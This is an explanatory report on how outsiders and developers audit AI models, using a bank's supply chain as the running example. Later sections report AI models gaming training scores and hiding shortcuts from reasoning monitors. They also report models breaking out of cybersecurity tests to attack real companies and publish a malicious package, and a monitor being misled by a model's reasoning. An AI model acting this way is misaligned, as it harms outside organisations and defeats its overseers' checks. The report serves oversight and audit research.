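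Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies probably did worse at the time. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed over the years, although they did not measure this. All three researchers helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can meet it in full while describing a badly flawed test.

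### How a published score can mislead: OpenAI's o3

In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI concluded that the model was close to, but still below, the level at which it would treat a model as a high biological risk. Part of the evidence was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. A reader might reasonably have concluded that o3 was no more capable in this area.

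SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, meaning it can no longer separate better models from worse ones.

SecureBio's recommendation came out after the system card, so OpenAI did not ignore it. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because the questions differed slightly between the two versions. Still, the two scores of 59% supported OpenAI's conclusion less than they seemed to. The later score does not show that o3 was dangerous either, since OpenAI had not said publicly what score would have crossed its risk threshold.

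Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a different gap, as it compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. The company concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for dangerous help with such weapons. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the comparison. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Google DeepMind may still have been right, because a model can do well on a written test without being able to help build a weapon. But a reader of its report could not have known that the model was performing at expert level on these tests.

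D could make the same mistake with a harmless-looking number. If A reports that its model answers 97% of consumer-law questions correctly, D should check whether the questions were multiple-choice, because the bank's customers will ask questions without listing possible answers.

### What outside studies add to the developer's reports

Developers report even less about their models' effects on society. Reuel and colleagues studied reporting on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They collected 186 reports developers issued at release and 248 later sources, most of them studies or leaderboards by outsiders. They scored the detail from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough to understand and interpret the evaluation), and interviewed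 ten people who worked for developers.

Reuel and colleagues scored how fully each source reported its evaluations, not how good the evaluations were. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64, and the gap appeared in all seven topics. Part of the gap probably arose because they searched for peer-reviewed outside studies of each topic, while a developer's release report covers a whole model.

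Comparing reports from the same company over time avoids much of this problem, and some companies' reports became less informative. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT and its first two Llama models, but mentioned bias testing only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Environmental reporting across the field dropped sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

Bias and unequal performance probably matter most to the bank. D might want to know whether the model serves customers who write in imperfect English as well as it serves others. If A's system card has nothing on this, D should search for outside studies of the same model. D is more likely to find them if A's model is well known, because outside evaluators concentrate on popular models. Those evaluators can't work out some facts unless A discloses them, such as how many people labelled its data and what it paid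 them.

### What an audit card adds

A test report should also explain the circumstances of the test. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way to do this, either in a separate document or as part of a system card. An audit card covers six things:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise
- what they evaluated and why
- how they did it
- what access, time and computing power they had
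- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

For each of these, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

Staufer and colleagues gave 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025 an average score of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 2. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what had been evaluated (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and how auditors were selected and paid (0.15). An outside evaluation may therefore look more independent or thorough than it was. The sample is small, and the scores again measure the reporting, not the work itself.

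The most useful item for D may be the conditions under which the results stop being valid, which few people would think to include. Staufer and colleagues give substantial fine-tuning and a change in the system's components as examples. C has done both to A's model. If A stated in its audit card that the results no longer held after fine-tuning, D would know to ask C for new tests.

### What EU law requires from developers

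The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models two documentation duties. The first is to keep technical documentation up to date and give it, on request, to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also describe how they evaluated the model and what they found.

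The second duty is to provide documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model. The European Commission explains that these companies need to understand a model well enough to integrate it and meet their own legal obligations. The documentation must therefore cover what the model can and cannot do. The duty does not override trade secrets. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

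In the bank's supply chain, vendor C is clearly a downstream provider and can expect this documentation from A. D's position is less clear. D might count as a provider itself, because it offers the assistant under its own name, but it does not integrate A's model directly. D's safest course is to require C to pass the documentation on, as it might with an AI bill of materials.

The public gets much less. Providers must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Wan and colleagues note that the Act otherwise requires little public disclosure from model developers, so a future Index could show higher scores for training data but little change elsewhere.

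### What the AI Office can demand since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could engage with providers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

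Further rules followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, they set out how providers must grant access to a model, how the European Commission appoints independent experts, and how it protects confidential information. The AI Office still prefers to begin with what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that they asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

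The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises an earlier news report, says the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

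This power lets the AI Office see documents that D will never see, and D might benefit indirectly if the Office made A fix something. But the Office still has to decide whether to believe the documents. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. C can also use a confidential channel to report A for breaking the rules, for instance by withholding documentation.

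The rules on high-risk uses of AI would give deployers such as D more documents of their own, including the provider's instructions for use. But the EU has delayed these rules until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the European Commission announced in July 2026. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. An assistant would probably count as high-risk if it decided who could borrow, but probably not if it only explained the bank's policies. From December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using them, and will need information from their suppliers to do so.

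### Why developers withhold information, and whether the reasons hold up

Companies most often cite trade secrecy as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 of the Index's 100 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons for some of the 30 items it withheld. It argued that competitors could work out its methods by combining computing power figures with details of a model's design, and that attackers could use information about its training data to poison it.

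Google's argument is plausible for some technical details, but it is harder to accept for everything that companies withhold, because others disclose the same things. IBM earned every available point for information about data, computing power and other inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a developer that has spent far more on a leading model may have more to lose from disclosing as much.

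Companies are inconsistent in citing security, which sounds like a stronger reason for withholding information. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google both disclosed how they protect their models from theft, yet cite security when withholding other information. Secrecy is easier to justify for details of weapons-related tests. Even there, Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer could black out the name of a pathogen in an example question, or show the full method to an independent party that then publicly confirms the method was sound.

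Anonymous interviewees gave Reuel and colleagues some less flattering reasons. One said that, in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental data to avoid looking bad. A third obstacle was that reliable methods of evaluation barely exist for some topics, such as privacy. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

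Commercial pressure can work in the other direction. One interviewee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". In the Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. C, which probably buys on behalf of many banks, may therefore get more from A than D could.

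Most of these are reasons not to publish something, and they may not apply to telling a customer in confidence. D can ask A, through C and under a confidentiality agreement, which version A tested, with which safeguards, and what result would have stopped the release. If A still refuses, D should record the gap and plan its own tests to account for it.

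## Auditing from inside the developer

Vendor C and bank D have to take most of A's test results on trust, but A's own staff can check them. They can open the training records, rerun a test with the same settings and ask the engineer who wrote it why the score changed. An internal audit organises this work so that someone other than that engineer judges the results.

### How an internal audit proceeds

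The procedure goes back to the framework that Raji and colleagues published in 2020, which borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance. It has five stages. If A were about to release a new version of its model, they might go like this:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors decide which uses and harms to cover. A's auditors might include consumer finance because they know that some banks use the current version.
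2. **Mapping.** They find out who built each part and who could be affected by it, and they interview the staff involved.
3. **Collecting records.** They gather the model card, descriptions of the training data, earlier test results and notes on design decisions. If a record is missing, they report the gap.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the model fail, then rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
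5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles, agree on a plan for repairs with the engineers and write a report for the people who decide on the release.

The sign-off should name the exact version it covers and the person who accepted each remaining risk. At follow-up, the auditors should rerun the failed tests on the version that A ships, since a late change can undo an earlier repair.

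### Whom the auditors report to

An auditor whose manager also sets the release date has a reason to judge the model leniently. In 2023, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that leading developers need a separate internal audit function that reports to the board of directors, like those at large banks. In the framework that professional auditors use, the teams that build a product manage its risks, safety or compliance specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs.

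By this standard, an internal auditor would leave testing A's model for dangerous abilities to safety researchers, and would ask whether the tests took place as promised, whether the board heard the results, and whether any result could have stopped the release. Schuett suggested that auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He accepted that an audit function slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value is limited by its auditors' ability to recognise bad practice.

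Developers publish much more about their safety teams than about any auditors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors, human reviewers and a team that checks the quality of training tasks, but doesn't mention auditors who report to the board. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a release. Such a committee can act on an audit report but relies on others to do the audit.

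The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. It asks signatories to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for checking their risk management. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it, so they presumably have such an arrangement, but outsiders cannot easily judge how independent it is.

### What an auditor can hold the developer to

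An auditor needs a standard to judge the company against. For the most serious risks, that standard is usually the developer's safety framework, which sets out how the company plans to manage catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit in 2024.

In December 2025 researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

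Many of the scores are low because the commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether the company has kept them, and this matters more to an internal auditor than the scores themselves. If A promises to "test thoroughly for serious risks before release", its auditors can confirm little more than that some testing took place. If A instead promises to run a named test on the final version, and to delay the release if the score exceeds 20%, the auditors can check the version, the date, the score and the decision.

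A safety framework covers only catastrophic risks, so even a perfect one would not help with the bank's wrong deadlines. For ordinary faults, A's auditors could use the claims in its system card, its contracts with B and C, and its documentation duties under the AI Act.

### Records that let an auditor reconstruct what happened

A system card describes a model at one moment. To investigate a complaint months later, an auditor needs to know what was running when the incident happened. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a continuous log of technical changes and the decisions that authorised them.

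One example is a bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which fine-tuned version of the model answered the customer, which prompt and settings were active, which customers had access, and who approved any urgent changes. Companies often have this information, but it is spread across configuration files, test records and emails.

Each entry in the proposed log records the time, the person or system responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. A developer with many clients needs the deployment identifier to tell which client had which configuration. Approvals and waivers have their own entries, which give the reason for the decision and any conditions. If A's head of safety allowed a release with one test unfinished, the log would record who approved the waiver, which version it covered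 and when it expired.

The log also has to show whether anyone has altered it. A simple method is a hash chain:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous one, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the edit. But someone who controls the whole file could change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. A should therefore record some of the hashes with an outside timestamping service, one of the safeguards Ojewale and colleagues suggest.

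They built a small open-source version to show that the log needs few changes to existing software, but do not report a trial in a working company. They also point out that a log proves the order of events but not their causes. It also cannot show an event that nobody recorded.

Suppose a customer of bank D complains in June that the assistant told her in March she was too late to dispute a payment. The records that would explain the answer belong to four companies.

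| What the auditor needs to know | Who has the record | What reaches the other companies |
|---|---|---|
| What A tested before release, and who approved it | A | The system card, unless A shares more |
| Which version of the model answered | B | Perhaps a version label, if C passes it on to D |
| What the fine-tuning changed | C | Usually nothing |
| Whether a filter removed part of the answer | C | D sees only the shortened answer |
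| Which leaflet the assistant used | D | B and C may process the text without knowing that it is out of date |
| Whether the customer lost money | D | Nothing, unless D reports it |

The companies could connect these records without handing them over. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish signed references to its log entries. Each reference would contain a version number, a hash and a short statement such as "this version passed test X". D's auditor could then confirm that A's record exists and concerns the right version, but would still have to trust A on the test's quality.

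### Training errors that internal checks missed

Access to all the records is useful only if someone looks at them. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of cheating. Most developers try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, because the model might learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

In spring 2026 Anthropic found that some of its training runs had done this by accident, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by outside researchers, the error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing. The critique argues that someone reading 100 random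 examples of what the scoring system received would probably have caught it. The arithmetic supports this:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998

The reader would have had to know what to look for, and the sample would have had to cover every kind of task. A sample of coding tasks would have missed the faulty episodes, which all came from office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a few science and engineering tasks. A sample of 100 episodes would have had at most a 1% chance of finding an earlier fault, which had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. For errors this rare, the critique suggests an automated check that changes only the written reasoning and tests whether the model's score changes.

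How much harm the error did is uncertain. One reader objected that the reasoning would not have affected the score if the scoring system checked only whether the model had completed the task. Another replied that such systems often judge the model's conduct as well. The critique also acknowledges that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not depend much on the written reasoning.

Anthropic responded by stopping all changes to its training environments for about a month from April. A training environment is a task together with the software in which the model attempts it. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or tasks that rewarded cheating, and put them back only after repair. They also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept faulty environments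 in use longer.

Internal checks had worked better in February, when staff saw Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They suspected the model was writing the notes to raise its training score, and discarded three days of training. Outsiders could not have done this, because the model was not yet finished.

Google made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that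 the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 1,000 to 1,260, disclosed shortcuts would fall from 888 to about 801, while undisclosed shortcuts would roughly quadruple, from 112 to about 459. An auditor who counted only the disclosed shortcuts would report a fall of about 10%.

In a comparable run where the scoring system could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the figures may not hold for a full-sized run. An auditor should still compare what a model writes in its reasoning with what it does.

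### Four break-ins that Anthropic found months later

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents within a day. The earliest dated from April, at least twelve weeks before the search.

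The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff came across in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

All four incidents took place in exercises that Irregular, a security company, had built for Anthropic. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew.

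| Model | What it did | What it did when the systems appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | Described the company as real in its reasoning and carried on |
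| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software; 15 outside systems installed it | Described the internet as a simulation and carried on |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic had the evidence in its own files throughout. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". When it contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, neither of the two it could reach had detected the intrusion.

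### What Anthropic's staff could test

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models' reasoning had repeatedly described the internet as part of the exercise. In September it instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements.

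Staff reached the new conclusion through experiments on the original transcripts. They showed each piece of evidence from the PyPI incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so at only 1% of its steps.

They also restarted the model from just before it committed to the attack, this time with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility in its reasoning rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger evidence. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

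An outside tester with black-box access could not have run these experiments, because they require the full transcript, the exact model version, and a way to resume the model's work from any point. The researchers also examined the model's internal activations, which gave weak evidence that the model's statements did not always match its internal state. Other language models graded most of the results, and staff could not check every grade by hand.

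### Weighing access against conflicts of interest

Anthropic's first explanation was more flattering to the company than its second. The company attributes this to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, and nothing in its account suggests that it meant to mislead anyone. But readers of the July report could not test the explanation. The September assessment counts in favour of internal investigation, since Anthropic publicly corrected itself and admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, which separately reviews its risk reports, examine transcripts and question staff for at least eight weeks.

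A check can also be unreliable if it depends on what the model writes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. They would have caught two of the three incidents it had studied in depth but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that the internet was simulated. A's auditors would be safer with evidence the model did not write, such as a network log showing a connection to an outside address.

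Internal auditing is weakest once the model leaves the company. After the incidents, Anthropic recreated parts of them as new tests. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack and extra safeguards are in place. But it also says that designing tests that predict a model's behaviour after release is an unsolved research problem.

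A's auditors can test the base model on questions about payment disputes, but not as it runs in the bank's assistant, with C's fine-tuning, C's filters and D's old leaflet. They could ask C for a copy of the finished package and a summary of customers' complaints, if the contract allowed it. If D's complaints never reach A, the auditors have no particular reason to include payment deadlines in the next audit.

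## Deciding how much access an outside auditor needs

An outside auditor lacks the conflict of interest that A's staff have, but it can examine only what A allows. Suppose bank D and several other banks hire an auditor to check A's model. A offers access through an ordinary endpoint, with as many queries as the banks will pay for. The auditor has to decide whether that is enough or whether to insist on also seeing the model's internals or A's training records.

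### The dispute over black-box testing

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and also describes its advantages. The results come from the actual system, so they are concrete evidence of how it behaves. The method works for any model design, is easy for an auditor to repeat, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access.

Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is too little for a rigorous audit. Black-box testing can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every possible question. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to find out whether a dangerous ability comes back, since a few harmful examples can undo safety training.

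White-box access can even provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, a model would be unlikely to flatter users by agreeing with their politics if its internal activations contained no trace of their political views. An auditor with black-box access could only collect examples and judge them one by one.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the model. If A's auditor learned that an unrepresentative group had rated the training answers, it would know which biases to look for.

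Both sides agree that an auditor needs at least black-box access, but they disagree about how often an auditor needs more. This matters because developers have reasons to refuse deeper access.

### What developers fear from wider access

Companies resist wider access mainly to protect trade secrets and private information, as Goyal, Cen and Ho explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). A leak of the weights would be worse, because whoever had them could run the model without A's safeguards. Black-box access carries risks too, and A already takes some of them with every customer it serves. Outsiders have used ordinary endpoints to work out features of a model's design, recover passages of its training data and train imitations of it.

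Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the extra risk. A could keep the weights on its own servers and let the auditor run analyses there remotely, which they call "de facto white-box access". The auditor could develop its tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. A would need to screen the results, because some internal numbers could let the auditor reconstruct the weights. If A objected to a request, somebody independent would have to settle the disagreement.

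Alternatively, the auditor could work at A's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Nuclear inspectors already work on site. Casper and colleagues point out that A's own employees, whom rival developers regularly recruit, may be a greater risk than auditors. Newer technical protections are less proven. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems outside normal use.

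### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues think people debating access overlook an auditor's need for data (the number of queries it can make) and computing power. They simulated auditors with different amounts of all three to find out which helped most.

Each simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that estimates some fact about the model under audit. If *S* is everything the auditor can observe and *ψ* is the fact it wants to know, the probe *h* produces an estimate

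*ψ̂* = *h*(*S*).

The researchers train the probe on cases where they know the true answer, then test it on new ones. They do this for many combinations of access *ℓ*, number of queries *n* and probe size *p*, and record the best result for each combination as *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*). These results form a performance surface, whose height represents the quality of the audit.

A level curve joins combinations of access and queries that give equally good audits. If one curve passes through both "wide access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", the auditor can exchange one for the other. For example, if A refused to reveal its model's activations, the auditor could ask for more queries instead. But if the curves run parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't improve the audit, so the auditor has no reason to negotiate for it.

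Goyal and colleagues drew these curves for three kinds of audit.

| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Least access | The model's yes-or-no prediction | The model's yes-or-no prediction | Text of the reply |
| Next level | Raw score behind the prediction | Raw score behind the prediction | Probabilities of the words in the reply |
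| Most access | All three hidden layers | All three hidden layers | Activations at six depths |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

### Measuring a fairness gap

The first experiment concerned the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained each of the 1,650 classifiers on its own artificial data, which described each person with five numbers, one of them marking the person's group. To produce a wide range of gaps between the groups, they rewarded some models for a large gap and penalised others for it. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the models and used 253 new ones for the final test.

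More queries reduced the probe's average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Wider access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, probably because the auditor can estimate a gap between two averages of the model's outputs from the outputs themselves, and mainly needs enough of them.

A calculation for the bank shows how many "enough" might be. Suppose D lets its assistant approve refunds of small fees, and the auditor sends it 100 requests in fluent English and 100 in imperfect English. The assistant approves 40% of the first group and 30% of the second. The 95% margin of error on the gap is

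1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points.

The true gap could therefore lie anywhere from about −3 to 23 points, and the auditor can't rule out equal treatment. To reduce the margin to 3 points, it would need

*n* = 1.96² × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.03² ≈ 1,920

requests per group, or about 3,840 in total. A's weights would do little to reduce that number. They could make the queries cheaper, if the auditor could run the model on its own computers, but the auditor would then be testing A's model without C's filters or D's prompt.

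### Detecting a manipulated answer

Access mattered much more when the company under audit was cheating. For example, if an auditor asks about an applicant whom a lender's model rejects, the lender could secretly run the model on a similar applicant whom it accepts and report that result. Goyal and colleagues simulated this in their second experiment. For each query, they substituted the closest input that received the opposite prediction with similar confidence, and the probe had to tell these substitutes from honest answers.

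They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or number of queries. Access to the raw score raised the average by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it retained details of the input that later layers had lost. The resulting average of about 0.69 includes auditors with a single query per model, who did little better than guessing at any level of access. Queries beyond about 100 per model made little difference.

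At the lowest level of access, no number of queries can make up for the information the auditor lacks. How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In an earlier version, the researchers picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction. These substitutes tended to be borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, so a probe that used the raw score detected nearly all of them.

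### Detecting lies in language models

The third experiment used existing language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each model had answered questions such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, sometimes with an instruction to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had received that instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

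The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the auditor could observe | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All of these and five more layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

More queries could partly make up for less access here. An auditor with 3,000 replies and no access to hidden layers did nearly as well as one with 100 replies and access to a single hidden layer. Beyond the first layer, the other five added very little, so A could grant much less than full access and still allow a good audit. A larger probe helped only slightly.

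How well text alone could substitute for access to a model's layers differed between models. With 3,000 replies and a small probe, text alone gave a score of 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral's model, whose score also improved more with access to deeper layers. A rule about access that suited one model could therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, models gave a wrong answer to a dangerous question after the user stated a harmful purpose, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training examples often made this problem worse, perhaps because the probe had learned to recognise signs of the instruction to lie. An auditor with excellent access could therefore report finding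 no lies after looking for only one kind.

### Limits of the three experiments

Every point on a performance surface is a lower bound, because it records the best probe that Goyal and colleagues tried, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources. They found that an auditor with access only to predictions could not detect manipulation, but they showed this only for their own probes and the particular manipulation they tested.

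Two of the experiments used tiny classifiers and artificial data. Fairness audits of language models may plausibly also depend mostly on the number of queries, but these results don't establish this. The lie-detection experiment used large models but simple, ready-made questions. None of the simulated auditors had the weights, the training data or the company's internal records, and none could choose its next question based on the last answer.

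The banks' auditor also couldn't draw these curves for A's model, since that would require the full access it is trying to negotiate. It would have to rely on curves for similar models, and the difference between Gemma and Mistral shows how misleading that could be.

### Searching for a hidden objective

It is harder to find a fault when nobody has told the auditor what to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues organised an auditing game to test this. They trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective that was a form of reward hacking (getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted). Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

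*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could use only an API did not. This supports Casper and colleagues' side of the dispute, but four teams are very few, and a team's skill or luck could explain the result. The result also doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference.

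Human teams can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained to be less likely to confess to it. The agent could submit ten guesses per investigation and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

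With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were also black-box, and in each of them a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts:

- Asking the model to continue raw text, with no chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- Making it write the user's next message raised success to 53.2%.
- Choosing the first words of its reply raised success to 51.6%.

White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. The auditing agent often failed to turn a useful clue into the right guess, or followed a false lead from a noisy tool.

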